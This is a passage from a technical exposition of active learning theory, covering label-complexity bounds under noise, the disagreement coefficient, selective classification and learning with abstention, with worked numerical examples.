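**The factor θ².** As in the realizable case, halving R means removing the hypotheses that disagree with h* on more than about 1/(2θ) of R. When every label is correct, this takes on the order of 2θ labels. When labels can be wrong, A² has to measure a difference of about 1/(2θ) between two error rates, which takes on the order of (2θ)² labels, hence the factor θ². With θ = 10, the difference is 5 percentage points, and the label counts are on the order of 20 and 400. Hsu notes that Hanneke also proved that A² can need on the order of θ² labels, so the factor comes from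 the algorithm and not just from the analysis.

The term ν²/ε² comes from the size of the disagreement region. Two hypotheses with error rates near ν can disagree on up to about 2ν of the inputs if they make their mistakes in different places. The region where any of these hypotheses disagree can therefore have a probability of up to 2θν. Within that region, an overall difference of ε in error rate becomes a difference of ε/(2θν), and detecting it takes on the order of θ²ν²/ε² labels. When ν is no larger than ε, ν²/ε² is at most 1 and the noise hardly matters.

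The other factors play the same part as in the realizable case.

### The later bound, with a single θ

If we leave out δ and smaller logarithmic factors, the algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues needs a number of labels of order

θ · (d·log²(1/ε) + d·ν²/ε²).

In this bound, θ is the largest ratio over radii of at least ε + ν, since the noise makes smaller radii irrelevant. We can derive the bound from the chance that the learner asks for each input's label.

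1. After n inputs, the learner asks about x only if some hypothesis that disagrees with h* on x still has an error rate of at most a constant times ν + β². Here β² is of order d·log(n)/n.
2. Such a hypothesis is within a distance of that order from h*. By the definition of θ, the next input is therefore disputed with probability at most a constant times θ·(ν + β²).
3. Adding this up over m inputs gives an expected number of questions of order θ·(νm + d·log²m).
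4. To reach an error rate of ν + ε, the learner needs m to be of order d·(ε + ν)/ε², which is also the number of labels that passive learning needs. Then νm is of order d·ν/ε + d·ν²/ε². The part d·ν/ε is never larger than both d and d·ν²/ε², so we can drop it.

The term d·log²(1/ε) comes from narrowing down the hypotheses, as in CAL. The term d·ν²/ε² comes from the inputs that stay in dispute because several hypotheses are almost as good as h*. The coefficient θ appears only once because the learner compares hypotheses on the whole stream, including the inferred labels, and θ affects only how many of the stream's labels it has to request.

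For linear separators and data distributed uniformly on a sphere in p dimensions, θ is of order √p and d is p. The number of labels therefore grows like p² for A² and like p^(3/2) for the later algorithm, a factor of 10 apart in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants. Balcan and colleagues' original guarantee for A² on the sphere also required ν to be below ε/(16√p), which is ε/160 in 100 dimensions.

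The next table compares the terms that depend on noise, for d = 10, ν = 1% and ε = 0.1%. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between the numbers are meaningful.

| θ | Passive learning, dν/ε² | A², θ²dν²/ε² | Dasgupta and colleagues, θdν²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 50,000 |

In these terms, the later algorithm improves on passive learning by a factor of 1/(θν), so it helps whenever θ is well below 1/ν. A² improves on it by a factor of 1/(θ²ν), so it helps only when θ is well below 1/√ν, which is 10 in this example.

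All three columns contain 1/ε². Once ε is much smaller than ν, halving ε therefore requires about four times as many labels with any of these methods, and the active learner's advantage levels off at a fixed factor. The ν²/ε² term is unavoidable in general, but Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* shows that the factor θ multiplying it can be avoided.

### What the learner can fall back on

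When θ is large, these bounds can exceed the number of labels a passive learner needs, as the table shows for A². Both algorithms have a separate guarantee that doesn't depend on θ for this case.

For A², Balcan and colleagues compare the algorithm with a passive learner that uses the same kind of upper and lower bounds on a random sample. If the passive learner needs M labels to make its bounds accurate to within ε, A² needs at most about 2M. In the first round, R may contain every input, and M labels are always enough to finish. By the second round, R contains at most half of the inputs, so the bounds only have to be accurate to within 2ε, which takes at most M/2 labels. The third round takes at most M/4, and the total M + M/2 + M/4 + … is at most 2M. (M has to be slightly larger than for an ordinary passive learner, because A² computes bounds many times and each set needs a smaller chance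 of failure.)

The later algorithm has a simpler guarantee. It requests at most one label per input and needs on the order of (d/ε)·(1 + ν/ε) inputs, up to logarithms, which is the usual number for passive learning. Even if it requested every label, it would therefore need no more labels than passive learning usually does. The bound with θ is consistent with this, because θ is at most 1/(ε + ν) when the radii start at ε + ν, and substituting that value into θ·d·(1 + ν²/ε²) gives at most (d/ε)·(1 + ν/ε).

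Both guarantees compare the active learner with a general bound for passive learning, so a passive learner could still do somewhat better on a particular problem. They also require wide enough margins. A user who finds the learner too cautious might reduce g to save labels, but one wrong inference can then permanently exclude h*, because every later hypothesis has to agree with the inferred labels. Hsu gives this danger as a reason to prefer methods that don't enforce a version space.

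## How much can asking save when no hypothesis is perfect?

The label bounds for A² and for the later algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues both contain the factor ν²/ε². No choice of questions can avoid this factor, because it takes many labels to tell apart two hypotheses with nearly equal error rates. In both bounds it is multiplied by θ, and for nearly two decades it was unclear whether θ came from the problem or only from the methods.

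This section uses one example throughout. The best hypothesis has an error rate of ν = 5% and the permitted excess is ε = 1%, so the learner needs an error rate below 6%.

### Two slightly biased coins

Suppose there are two kinds of input, and the learner can't distinguish inputs of the same kind. The common kind makes up 89% of the distribution and always has the label −. The rare kind makes up the other 11%, and each rare input's label is drawn independently. One label has probability 54.5% and the other 45.5%, but the learner doesn't know which label is more likely. H contains two hypotheses. Both label common inputs −, but one labels rare inputs + and the other labels them −.

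The better hypothesis is wrong on 45.5% of the rare inputs, which gives it an error rate of 5% over all inputs. The other is wrong on 54.5% of the rare inputs, so its overall error rate is 6%, which just misses the target. The learner therefore has to find out which of the two is better, and only asking for labels on rare inputs helps.

The two probabilities are 1/2 + γ and 1/2 − γ, where γ = 1/22. After n answers, the expected number of + answers is γn above or below n/2, while chance moves the count by about √n/2 in either direction. The expected difference exceeds this chance variation once γn is larger than √n/2, so n must be of order 1/γ². A learner that goes with the majority needs about 325 answers to be right 95% of the time, about 800 for 99.5%, and about 1,300 for 99.95%. Each tenfold cut in the error probability δ therefore adds roughly 500 answers.

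The learner could instead stop as soon as one label leads by 17. This takes about 170 answers on average and gives slightly better than 95% confidence, but the average also grows like 1/γ².

For general ν and ε, the rare inputs have probability 2ν + ε and γ is ε/(2(2ν + ε)). When ε is much smaller than ν, γ is about ε/(4ν), so the number of answers is of order ν²/ε².

A passive learner faces the same coin but sees a rare input only 11% of the time, so it needs about 2,950 labels to collect 325 useful ones. In general, it needs ν/ε² labels, up to a constant factor, which is 1/ν times as many as the active learner needs. All of the saving comes from skipping inputs whose labels couldn't affect the choice of hypothesis.

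### From one coin to d coins

A richer class can contain many such coins. Suppose H can label d inputs in every possible way. One input has most of the probability and a fixed label, while the others share the rest equally and each have their own coin. The answers about one coin give no information about the others. With biases a few times larger than before, the learner must get most of the coins right to reach its target, so it needs order ν²/ε² answers for each coin.

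An active learner needs on the order of dν²/ε² labels in total. A passive learner needs on the order of dν/ε², because each coin now comes up d times less often in a random sample. In our example, ignoring constants, the active learner needs 25d labels and the passive learner needs 500d.

Matti Kääriäinen proved a lower bound of order ν²/ε² in 2006, and Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford strengthened it in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008). Price and Zhou credit both works for the bound with the factor d in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023). Beygelzimer and colleagues also state the result for a stream of T inputs, where an active learner must request about νT labels. For the 500d inputs that passive learning needs here, that is about 25d labels.

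The argument also works without random labels. We can replace the rare kind of input with a huge number of different inputs, each with a fixed label, and make 54.5% of those labels the same. Each question then lands on a new input, so the answers look like coin tosses. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) use this kind of construction for passive learning in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. They find that fixed labels help substantially if any two hypotheses differ on at most K inputs. The number of labels needed then grows like K^(1/3)/ε, for fixed d and up to logarithms, because the learner can memorise the labels it has seen. The 1/ε² rate remains for thresholds on a line, because two thresholds differ on infinitely many inputs.

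### What θ did to the proven saving

The older upper bounds multiply the 25 by θ. For linear separators with uniform directions in 16 dimensions, θ is about 10 and the proven rate is 250 labels per unit of d, half the passive rate. Once θ reaches 1/ν, which is 20 here, the bound is 500 and the proven saving is gone. (If we count only radii above ν + ε, θ can't exceed 1/0.06, or about 17. That leaves a saving of a sixth, which is smaller than the constants these formulas omit.)

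For intervals, rectangles and linear separators, which all have an infinite star number, θ reaches this limit under some distributions. The older theory therefore couldn't rule out that active learning was useless for these classes in the worst case. The lower bound contains no θ, so it couldn't show that this was the case.

### Noise that stays away from a coin toss

The coin argument needs labels that are close to 50–50. Massart noise, also called bounded noise, rules these out. Under Massart noise, the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives every input its more probable label, belongs to H, and there is a constant β below 1/2 such that the less probable label has probability at most β at every input.

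The noisy thresholds in the previous section satisfied this condition with β = 5%, since the teacher was equally unreliable on every input. They had the same best error rate as the coin example, 5%, but the problem is far easier. Suppose the learner could get several independent answers about one input and waited until one label led by three. It would need 3.3 answers on average and would pick the wrong label about once in 6,900 tries. With β = 45%, the same reliability would take a lead of 44 and an average of about 440 answers.

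An input in a pool has only one label, so asking about it twice gives nothing new. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang therefore divide the inputs into cells in such a way that the Bayes-optimal label is nearly constant within almost every cell. The learner asks about different inputs in a cell until the majority is clear, and then passes the majority label to an algorithm designed for noise-free labels. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of labels under Massart noise is at most of order

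min{s, (1 − 2β)d/ε} / (1 − 2β)².

At β = 5%, dividing by (1 − 2β)² raises the number of labels by only 23%. The result is otherwise close to the noise-free case, so the number grows like 1/ε only if the star number s is infinite.

### When some labels are nearly coin tosses

Real labels are often most uncertain near the boundary between the classes. Blurry images and ambiguous sentences are examples that Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, give of inputs that are much harder to label than others. Tsybakov noise allows such inputs but limits how common they can be. Let η(x) be the probability that input x has the label +. The Bayes-optimal classifier must again belong to H, and for some α between 0 and 1 and some constant c,

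P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ c·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t above 0.

Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, so that the best cut-off is 0.5. The inputs with η(x) within t of 1/2 make up a share 2t of the distribution. The exponent of t is 1, so α = 1/2. No β below 1/2 works, because η(x) comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. The condition restricts almost nothing when α is near 0, but as α approaches 1, near-ties become very rare and the condition approaches Massart noise.

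Passive learning under Tsybakov noise needs order ε^(α−2) labels for fixed d. The best general bound for active learning used to grow at the same rate when the star number s was infinite. Hanneke and Yang reduced the bound to ε^(2α−2) for α up to 1/2, whatever the value of s. For α above 1/2, the rate is ε^(2α−2) if s is finite and 1/ε if s is infinite. The next table gives these rates for ε = 1%, without constants, logarithms or the factor d.

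| α | Passive | Active, finite s | Active, infinite s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3,162 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 316 | 10 | 100 |

Active learning has a better rate than passive learning for every α strictly between 0 and 1 and every class of finite VC dimension. Surprisingly, the star number stops mattering when the noise is heavy. When α is at most 1/2, resolving the noise already takes at least order 1/ε labels. The noise-free search for a single + point would need about that many, so it adds little to the total.

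To get these rates, the learner can't wait for a clear majority in every cell. With 45% noise, it takes 440 answers to prevent a mistake that would raise the cell's error rate by 10 percentage points, while with 5% noise, 3.3 answers prevent a rise of 90 points. Hanneke and Yang's method therefore limits the questions it asks in the noisiest cells, where a wrong choice adds little error.

The improvement depends on exactly what we assume about the noise. Many analyses use a weaker assumption, the Bernstein class condition, which requires that

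P(h(x) ≠ h*(x)) ≤ a·(er(h) − er(h*))^α

for every h in H, with a constant a. In words, any hypothesis far from the best one must be noticeably worse. Tsybakov noise implies the same inequality for every possible classifier, including those outside H. Passive learning is about equally hard under both assumptions. But Hanneke and Yang show that under the Bernstein condition, some classes with an infinite star number need at least order ε^(α−2) active labels, which is the passive rate.

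Their example is a noisy version of the search for a single + point. At α = 1/2 and ε = 1%, there are about 10 candidate points, and each needs about 100 labels because they are split nearly 50–50, so the total is about 1,000, as in passive learning. Every other classifier in H differs from h* at only one point, so H satisfies the condition. A classifier outside H could differ from h* at all 10 points and still be only slightly worse, which Tsybakov noise doesn't allow.

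### When the majority label misleads

Hanneke and Yang also removed θ from the ν²/ε² term under what they call benign noise. This requires only that the Bayes-optimal classifier is in H and has an error rate of at most ν. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels is then at most of order

dν²/ε² + min{s, d/ε}.

With an infinite star number, this gives 25 + 100 labels per unit of d in our example, compared with 500 for passive learning. At ε = 0.1%, it gives 2,500 + 1,000, compared with 50,000. The second term comes from the search that even noise-free learning requires, and it makes up a smaller share of the total as ε falls.

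In the agnostic case, H may not contain the Bayes-optimal classifier, and the majority-label method can fail. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and labels are always + above 0.5 and between 0.10 and 0.15, and always − elsewhere. The best threshold is still 0.5, with an error rate of 5%. But in a cell between 0.10 and 0.15, every label is +, while the best threshold predicts −. If the learner passed that majority label to a noise-free algorithm such as CAL, the algorithm would discard the best threshold.

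For the agnostic case, Hanneke and Yang could therefore prove only the older kind of bound, in which min{s, 1/(ν + ε)} multiplies dν²/ε². They called it "a fascinating open question" whether the agnostic case could match the bound for benign noise.

### A saving for every class

Hanneke settled the main part of this question in 2025, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*. The paper proves that, for every hypothesis class, the leading term of the optimal number of labels in the agnostic case is smaller than in passive learning by a factor proportional to ν. That term doesn't involve θ or any similar measure, and a new general algorithm achieves it.

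Multiplying the passive rate dν/ε² by ν gives dν²/ε², the lower bound from the coins. In our example, this reduces the labels needed per unit of d from 500 to 25, even for a class and distribution with θ at its maximum. Ignoring constants, asking reduces the number of labels by a factor of 1/ν, so it saves most when H contains a good hypothesis. The factor is 100 when ν is 1%, but only about 3 when ν is 30%.

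The leading term dominates when ε is small compared with ν. Every method still needs at least order min{s, 1/ε} labels for the noise-free search, since adding noise can't make the worst case easier. For intervals, where d is 2, the leading term is 50 labels and the search term is 100 at ε = 1%. At ε = 0.1%, they are 5,000 and 1,000, compared with 100,000 for passive learning. If ν is zero, only the search term remains, and active learning needs labels at the passive rate for intervals. "Always better" in the title therefore applies to problems where no hypothesis is perfect.

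### Isolating the region where good hypotheses are far apart

Comparing two hypotheses takes many labels when they differ on many inputs but have nearly the same error rate. Only labels on the inputs where they differ affect the comparison, and most of these cancel out because they favor each hypothesis about equally often. If the hypotheses differ on a share D of inputs and their error rates differ by g, the comparison takes on the order of D/g² labels on randomly drawn inputs. When g is 1%, D/g² is 1,000 if D is 10% and 200 if D is 2%.

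A learner can find the pairs of hypotheses that take many labels to compare and set aside the regions where they differ. These regions stay small however large θ is, as an example shows. Suppose f and g both have error rates of about 5% and differ on 4% of inputs. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those inputs, so each is wrong on about half of them, or 2% of all inputs. Their other mistakes, on about 3% of all inputs, are where they agree.

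Outside the 4% of inputs where f and g differ, f errs on only 3% of the whole distribution. If another pair is close to the best on these remaining inputs and again differs on 4%, setting that region aside too leaves some hypothesis with mistakes on only about 1%. At most another 2% can then be set aside before no mistakes remain. The regions set aside add up to about 10% of inputs, or 2ν. By contrast, the region where at least two hypotheses with error rates near ν disagree can be about θ times as large as ν, which may include every input.

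Both parts are now cheaper to handle:

- In the 10% set aside, a difference of 1 percentage point overall becomes 10 points, so a learner that concentrates its questions there needs order (2ν/ε)² labels per unit of d. This is of order ν²/ε², with no θ.
- In the other 90%, no expensive pairs remain. Any two good hypotheses differ on at most a small multiple of the gap between their error rates, so D/g² is of order 1/g. Getting the gap down to ε then takes order 1/ε labels, which grows more slowly than the ν/ε² of ordinary passive learning.

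The learner needs labels to know which hypotheses are still good, but it can measure how far apart they are using unlabelled inputs alone.

Hanneke and colleagues use a related construction for passive learning under Tsybakov noise, and they note that the 2025 proof also isolates regions adaptively. Their algorithm, called MERIT, starts with all inputs as its current region. Each round has three steps:

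1. Keep only the hypotheses whose error rate in the current region is close to the lowest.
2. Find two of these that differ on a large enough share of the region, and set aside all the inputs on which they differ. Repeat on what is left until there are no such pairs.
3. In the part that is left, find the hypothesis with the fewest errors. The part set aside becomes the current region for the next round.

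Each round allows twice as much noise as the one before, in that two hypotheses must be twice as far apart, relative to the permitted gap in their error rates, before the algorithm sets aside the region where they disagree. Under Tsybakov noise, noisier regions must be smaller, so examples fall least often in the last region, which is the noisiest. The algorithm needs few rounds; with a million labels per unit of d, the formula gives six.

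The algorithm from Hanneke and colleagues returns a single hypothesis from H that does nearly as well as the local winner in every region. With high probability, h* meets this requirement, so at least one such hypothesis exists. The algorithm could instead combine the hypotheses from the different regions into one rule, but that rule might not belong to H.

For passive learning, this construction removes only a logarithmic factor. That closed a gap that had been open for about twenty years and left only constant factors to improve. A passive learner has to take labels wherever the random inputs fall, while an active learner can request most of its labels in the isolated region, which reduces ν/ε² to ν²/ε² in the calculation above.

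## How is asking related to declining to answer?

Every learner so far has had to return a rule that labels all inputs. A selective classifier may instead abstain on some of them, as a diagnostic program might leave an unclear scan to a doctor. Its coverage is the share of inputs on which it predicts, and its risk is its error rate on those inputs. It can usually lower its risk by abstaining more often.

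El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how much coverage a classifier can keep if its risk must be exactly zero. They worked in the realizable case, with a fully labeled random sample. Their classifier forms the version space V, predicts wherever all the hypotheses in V agree, and abstains everywhere else. The correct hypothesis f is in V, so every prediction is right. The abstention rate is the probability of DIS(V). The classifier can use the same two fits as CAL to decide whether to abstain on a new input.

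No other rule that guarantees zero errors can have higher coverage. Suppose another rule predicts + on some x in DIS(V). Some hypothesis h in V labels x as −, and h fits the whole sample. If h were the correct hypothesis, the learner could have received the same sample, and the other rule would be wrong about x. So that rule doesn't guarantee zero errors.

### What certainty costs

For a class of N hypotheses and m labelled examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate is at most

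(N·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

The bound on the abstention rate has N·ln 2 where the passive bound on the error rate has ln N. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 5%, about 990 examples guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, but guaranteeing an abstention rate of at most 1% takes about 69,600. The N·ln 2 term arises because the proof has to consider every set of hypotheses that could be the version space, and there are up to 2ᴺ of these. For some classes the factor N is unavoidable. If each hypothesis labels a different single point +, every point not yet sampled stays in dispute until the + appears.

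For infinite classes, coverage may be zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the inputs lie on two circular arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, and the correct separator is a line between them. After any number of examples, some line still fits them all but groups a given new point with the wrong arc. The classifier therefore abstains on every new input, with probability 1, even when any line that fits the sample would classify nearly all of them correctly.

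### The abstention rate is the rate of asking

After t examples, the selective classifier abstains on the next input if it lies in DIS(V), and CAL asks about it under the same condition. V is also the same for both, since the labels that CAL infers would not have changed it. So, given the first t examples,

P(CAL asks about input t + 1) = P(DIS(V)) = abstention rate after t examples.

Write Aₜ for the expected abstention rate after t examples. The expected number of questions on a stream of m inputs is then

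A₀ + A₁ + … + Aₘ₋₁.

In the 1,000-point run with thresholds, the abstention rate A₉₉₉ is 0.2%, so a selective classifier trained on 999 points predicts on 99.8% of new inputs on average. The expected number of questions for CAL, 13.6, is the sum of all the abstention rates up to that point.

A bound on abstention is therefore also a bound on questions. *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) uses this to derive exponential label savings for active learning from results about selective classifiers. If the abstention rate falls like a power of log t, divided by t, the number of questions grows only like a power of log m. On the two arcs, the abstention rate never falls, so CAL asks for every label.

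CAL can also train a selective classifier with few labels. After 1,000 points, it abstains on the same inputs as a learner with all 1,000 labels, but it has requested only about 14. Asking differs from declining to answer because the learner uses the label it receives. A selective classifier that refers an input to a doctor and ignores the diagnosis will keep referring similar inputs. If it adds each diagnosis to its data, it is running CAL and will abstain less and less often.

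### The examples that determine the version space

The version space compression set is the smallest subset of a labelled sample that gives the same V as the whole sample. We used it earlier to count CAL's questions for thresholds, and we write n̂ for its size. For thresholds, n̂ is 2 once both labels have appeared. For intervals, n̂ is at most 4 once the sample contains a +, because the two outermost + points and the nearest − on each side determine V. Until a + appears, n̂ is the size of the whole sample, because each − rules out tiny intervals that no other example rules out.

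Wiener and colleagues use n̂ to give upper and lower bounds on the number of labels CAL requests. CAL must request at least n̂ labels, because the labels it requests are enough to determine V.

For the upper bound, we use the fact that DIS(V) never contains a labelled example. The n̂ examples in the compression set determine the region, and the other m − n̂ examples all miss it. If a particular choice of n̂ examples gives a region with probability above a, the others all miss it with probability at most (1 − a)^(m − n̂). There are at most (em/n̂)^n̂ ways to choose the examples, so with probability at least 1 − δ the abstention rate is at most

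(n̂·ln(em/n̂) + ln(1/δ))/(m − n̂).

This version needs a value for n̂ fixed in advance, such as 2 for thresholds. Wiener and colleagues also allow for an n̂ that the learner can find only from the data, but the constants are then larger. For thresholds, with 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the abstention rate, while the true rate is below about 0.5% with the same confidence. Adding up such bounds over the stream shows that CAL asks at most about n̂·log²m questions, where n̂ is the largest value reached during the stream.

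The size n̂ is also related to the disagreement coefficient θ. Suppose the hypotheses within distance r of f disagree on a region of probability θr. In a sample of 1/r examples, about θ fall in that region, and for each of these, some hypothesis within distance r gives the opposite label from f. That hypothesis differs from f on at most a fraction r of inputs, so at least a quarter of the time it agrees with f on every other example in the sample. Then only this example can rule it out, so the compression set must include it. This makes n̂ at least a constant fraction of θ when θ is large. Also, n̂ can't exceed the number of questions CAL asks, which is at most about θ·d. So n̂ and θ are within a factor of d of each other, apart from logarithms.

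### Gaussian mixtures and rectangles

For some problems n̂ is easier to bound than θ. One example is learning linear separators in p dimensions when the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians with independent coordinates. A point's label adds nothing if the point lies inside the convex hull of other points with the same label, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. Every example in the compression set must therefore be a corner of the hull for its label. For these Gaussian inputs, the number of corners typically grows only like (log m)^(p−1). On the two arcs, however, every example is a corner and n̂ equals m.

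Wiener and colleagues conclude that for these mixtures CAL needs a number of labels of order

(log(1/ε))ᵖ · log(log(1/ε)/δ),

with a constant that depends on p and on the number of Gaussians. The exponent in the best earlier bound grew like p². Some growth with p is unavoidable, since for some of these mixtures CAL has to ask at least order (log m)^((p−1)/2) questions. The result is mainly useful in low dimensions. For a million inputs, (ln m)^(p−1) is about 191 in three dimensions but about 18 billion in ten, so there the bound allows CAL to ask about every input.

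Rectangles behave better. Suppose the coordinates are independent and continuous, and H contains only rectangles with probability at least λ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

n̂ ≤ (8p/λ)·ln(8p/δ).

The outermost + points determine the smallest rectangle the learner has to consider. On each side, the nearest − point that is level with the rectangle in all the other coordinates stops it from extending further. Any − points beyond that one are irrelevant on that side, and the few nearer ones can be counted. In the plane, with λ = 16% and δ = 5%, the bound is about 577 examples, whether the sample contains ten thousand or ten million. CAL's label complexity then grows in proportion to p/λ, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the earlier bound grew like p³. Wiener and colleagues also prove a lower bound for all active learners, which shows that for a fixed λ of at most 1/4, CAL is within logarithmic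 factors of the best possible method.

### Putting a price on abstention

With noisy labels, no classifier that makes predictions can guarantee zero errors. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, aimed instead to match the best hypothesis h* on every input that receives a prediction. Under the Bernstein condition, the abstention rate goes to zero at a speed that depends on θ. But this requirement is strict, because it applies even to inputs whose labels are nearly coin flips, where the prediction makes little difference.

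Chow's error, named after C. K. Chow, relaxes this by charging a fixed price for abstention:

P(the classifier predicts and is wrong) + (1/2 − γ)·P(it abstains).

The user chooses γ, a small number. If γ is 0.01, abstaining counts as 0.49 of an error, slightly less than the average for a random guess. The goal is a Chow's error at most ε above ν, the ordinary error rate of h*.

The two biased coins from the previous section show why this helps. With ν = 5% and ε = 0.1%, the rare inputs make up 10.1% of the distribution, and their labels are so close to 50–50 that the learner needs about 27,600 of them to choose between the two hypotheses with 95% confidence. If the learner instead abstains on all rare inputs, it needs no labels, and its Chow's error is 0.49 × 10.1%, or about 4.95%, which is lower than the better hypothesis's error of 5%.

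In that example the learner was given in advance that the rare labels were close to 50–50. Otherwise it has to estimate this, but a rough estimate is enough. Suppose that, for one kind of input, the learner has narrowed the probability of a + to a range no wider than γ. If the range excludes 1/2, the learner can identify the better label and predicts it. If the range includes 1/2, all of it lies within γ of 1/2. Even the better label would then be wrong with probability at least 1/2 − γ, so the expected loss from abstaining is no higher than from predicting. Narrowing the range this far takes on the order of 1/γ² labels, however small ε is.

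The penalty for abstaining affects how many labels the learner needs. With Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence, it needs about 740 labels when γ is 0.1 but about 74,000 when γ is 0.01. A penalty very close to 1/2 discourages needless abstention, but the learner then saves labels only when ε is very small.

Zhu and Nowak (2022) point out in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* that the saving disappears if the learner has to compete with the best abstaining classifier instead of h*. The learner would then need to know whether the probability of a + is slightly above or below 1/2 + γ, which again takes order 1/ε² labels.

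### Abstaining where two good hypotheses differ

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, extended this idea to any class of finite VC dimension, with no assumptions about the labels. Their learner needs a number of labels of order

(d·θ(ε/γ)/γ²) · log²(d/(γεδ)).

If θ stays bounded, the number of labels grows like a power of log(1/ε). For thresholds it grows like log²(1/ε), whereas without abstention it can grow like 1/ε². Abstention alone doesn't achieve this, since a passive learner that may abstain still needs on the order of 1/(γε) labels, up to logarithmic factors.

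The method works in rounds with samples that double in size. As in A², the learner asks about disputed inputs and removes hypotheses that do significantly worse than the best. It then checks how far apart the remaining hypotheses are. Suppose two of them, g and h, differ on a share D of the inputs. On each of those inputs exactly one of them is wrong, so between them they make mistakes on D/2 on average. A classifier that follows them where they agree and abstains where they differ pays (1/2 − γ)·D instead. Its Chow's error is therefore

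(er(g) + er(h))/2 − γD.

If g and h are nearly as good as h* and D is large enough, this is lower than the error rate of h*. The learner can then stop without finding out which of the two is better, because it has met its target. If all the remaining hypotheses are close together, the region where they disagree has probability at most about θ times the largest distance between them, so the next round needs few labels. So in every round, either the learner can finish by abstaining or the region of disagreement is small.

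The bound still contains θ because, although abstaining removes the need for extra labels to overcome noise, the learner still needs labels to search. When θ is as large as it can be, the number of labels grows like 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, which is the rate for finding a narrow interval even when every label is correct.

This classifier can abstain even on inputs that are unambiguous. Suppose every rare input in the coin example has a fixed label that an expert would give without hesitation, and 50.5% of these labels are +. If H contains only one hypothesis that labels them all + and one that labels them all −, the better one is wrong on 49.5% of them, so abstaining on all of them with a penalty of 0.49 each gives a lower loss. A richer class might predict each one correctly. In the agnostic case, abstention can therefore indicate a limitation of H as well as label noise.

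### Not knowing yet, or nothing more to know

A learner may be unable to choose a label because it has too little data, or because both labels are almost equally likely. Asking for more labels helps only in the first case. This distinction isn't needed in the realizable case, where every disagreement within the version space comes from missing data.

Zhu and Nowak separate the two by working with functions that predict the probability of a +, called η(x) in the previous section. They assume that the true η is one of these functions. The learner keeps all the functions that fit the answers well, and for each input it looks at the range of probabilities they give. It asks only if the range includes 1/2 and also extends more than γ away from it. With γ = 0.05, for example:

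| Range for the probability of + | What the learner does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 to 0.91 | Predicts + | Every remaining function favours + |
| 0.20 to 0.85 | Asks | Either label could be much better |
| 0.48 to 0.60 | Asks | + might be clearly better |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | Abstains | The label is close to a coin flip in any case |

The second and fourth ranges are both centred near 1/2, so a learner that had only a single estimate of each probability would treat the two inputs alike. The width of the range shows which one is worth asking about.

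The learner asks only when the range is wider than γ, which becomes rare as answers accumulate. The number of labels is again polylogarithmic in 1/ε and proportional to 1/γ². The bound uses a version of the disagreement coefficient for probabilities, which is at most p for linear functions of p features, whatever the distribution. The ordinary θ has no such general bound for linear separators. The improvement depends on the assumption about η, which is much stronger than anything Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy require. Zhu and Nowak relax it slightly, allowing the best function to be wrong about η by up to ε. Zhu and Nowak's method is also practical to compute because it relies on regression.

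With high probability, Zhu and Nowak's classifier abstains only on inputs where η is within γ of 1/2, a property they call proper abstention. This is because the classifier abstains only when the whole range lies inside that band. An expert who receives the referred inputs therefore doesn't have to deal with easy ones.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's classifier comes close to proper abstention under Massart noise, if H contains the Bayes-optimal classifier. When 5% of the labels are wrong at random, ε is 1% and γ is small enough, it abstains on at most about 4.4% of inputs. A classifier with proper abstention wouldn't abstain on any.

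Proper abstention also helps a user who needs a label for every input, because replacing each abstention with a coin flip adds at most γ to the error rate on those inputs. With a suitable γ, there are no abstentions under Massart noise. There are few under Tsybakov noise, and Zhu and Nowak show that a suitable γ then gives the best possible dependence on ε.

### Spending the budget on noise

Without the option to abstain, a learner can waste its whole budget on inputs whose labels are equally likely to be + or −. Zhu and Nowak prove this for learners that ask whenever the range for η(x) includes 1/2. They construct a problem with two kinds of input that the learner can tell apart. For the hard kind, η is exactly 1/2. For the easy kind, the labels are either all + or all −, but the learner doesn't know which. The easy kind makes up only 0.05% of inputs when the budget is 1,000 questions.

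A classifier's predictions on the hard inputs make no difference, because any prediction there is wrong half the time. But the range for a hard input always includes 1/2, so the learner asks about all of them. With probability 61%, the first 1,000 inputs are all hard, which uses up the budget and leaves the learner to guess the label of the easy inputs. The expected excess error is small in this example, but for a budget of B questions it is of order 1/B, which is no better than labelling the first B inputs at random.

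A learner that can abstain stops asking about the hard inputs once it has established that their labels are close to 50–50. With γ = 0.1 and Hoeffding's margin, this takes about 740 of the 1,000 questions. The learner then skips hard inputs and asks only about easy ones. Eight identical answers are enough to rule out a probability of 1/2 at 95% confidence, so about 250 questions remain unused. However, the learner has to go through about 16,000 unlabelled inputs to find eight easy ones.

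## When is the region of disagreement the wrong place to ask?

The learner in the last example wasted its budget on random labels. A disagreement-based learner can waste just as many queries when every label is correct, because a single hypothesis that differs from the rest is enough to put an input in the region of disagreement. A learner that has to serve several populations at once may also need labels outside that region, for inputs on which all surviving hypotheses agree.

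### A pool where nearly every question is useless

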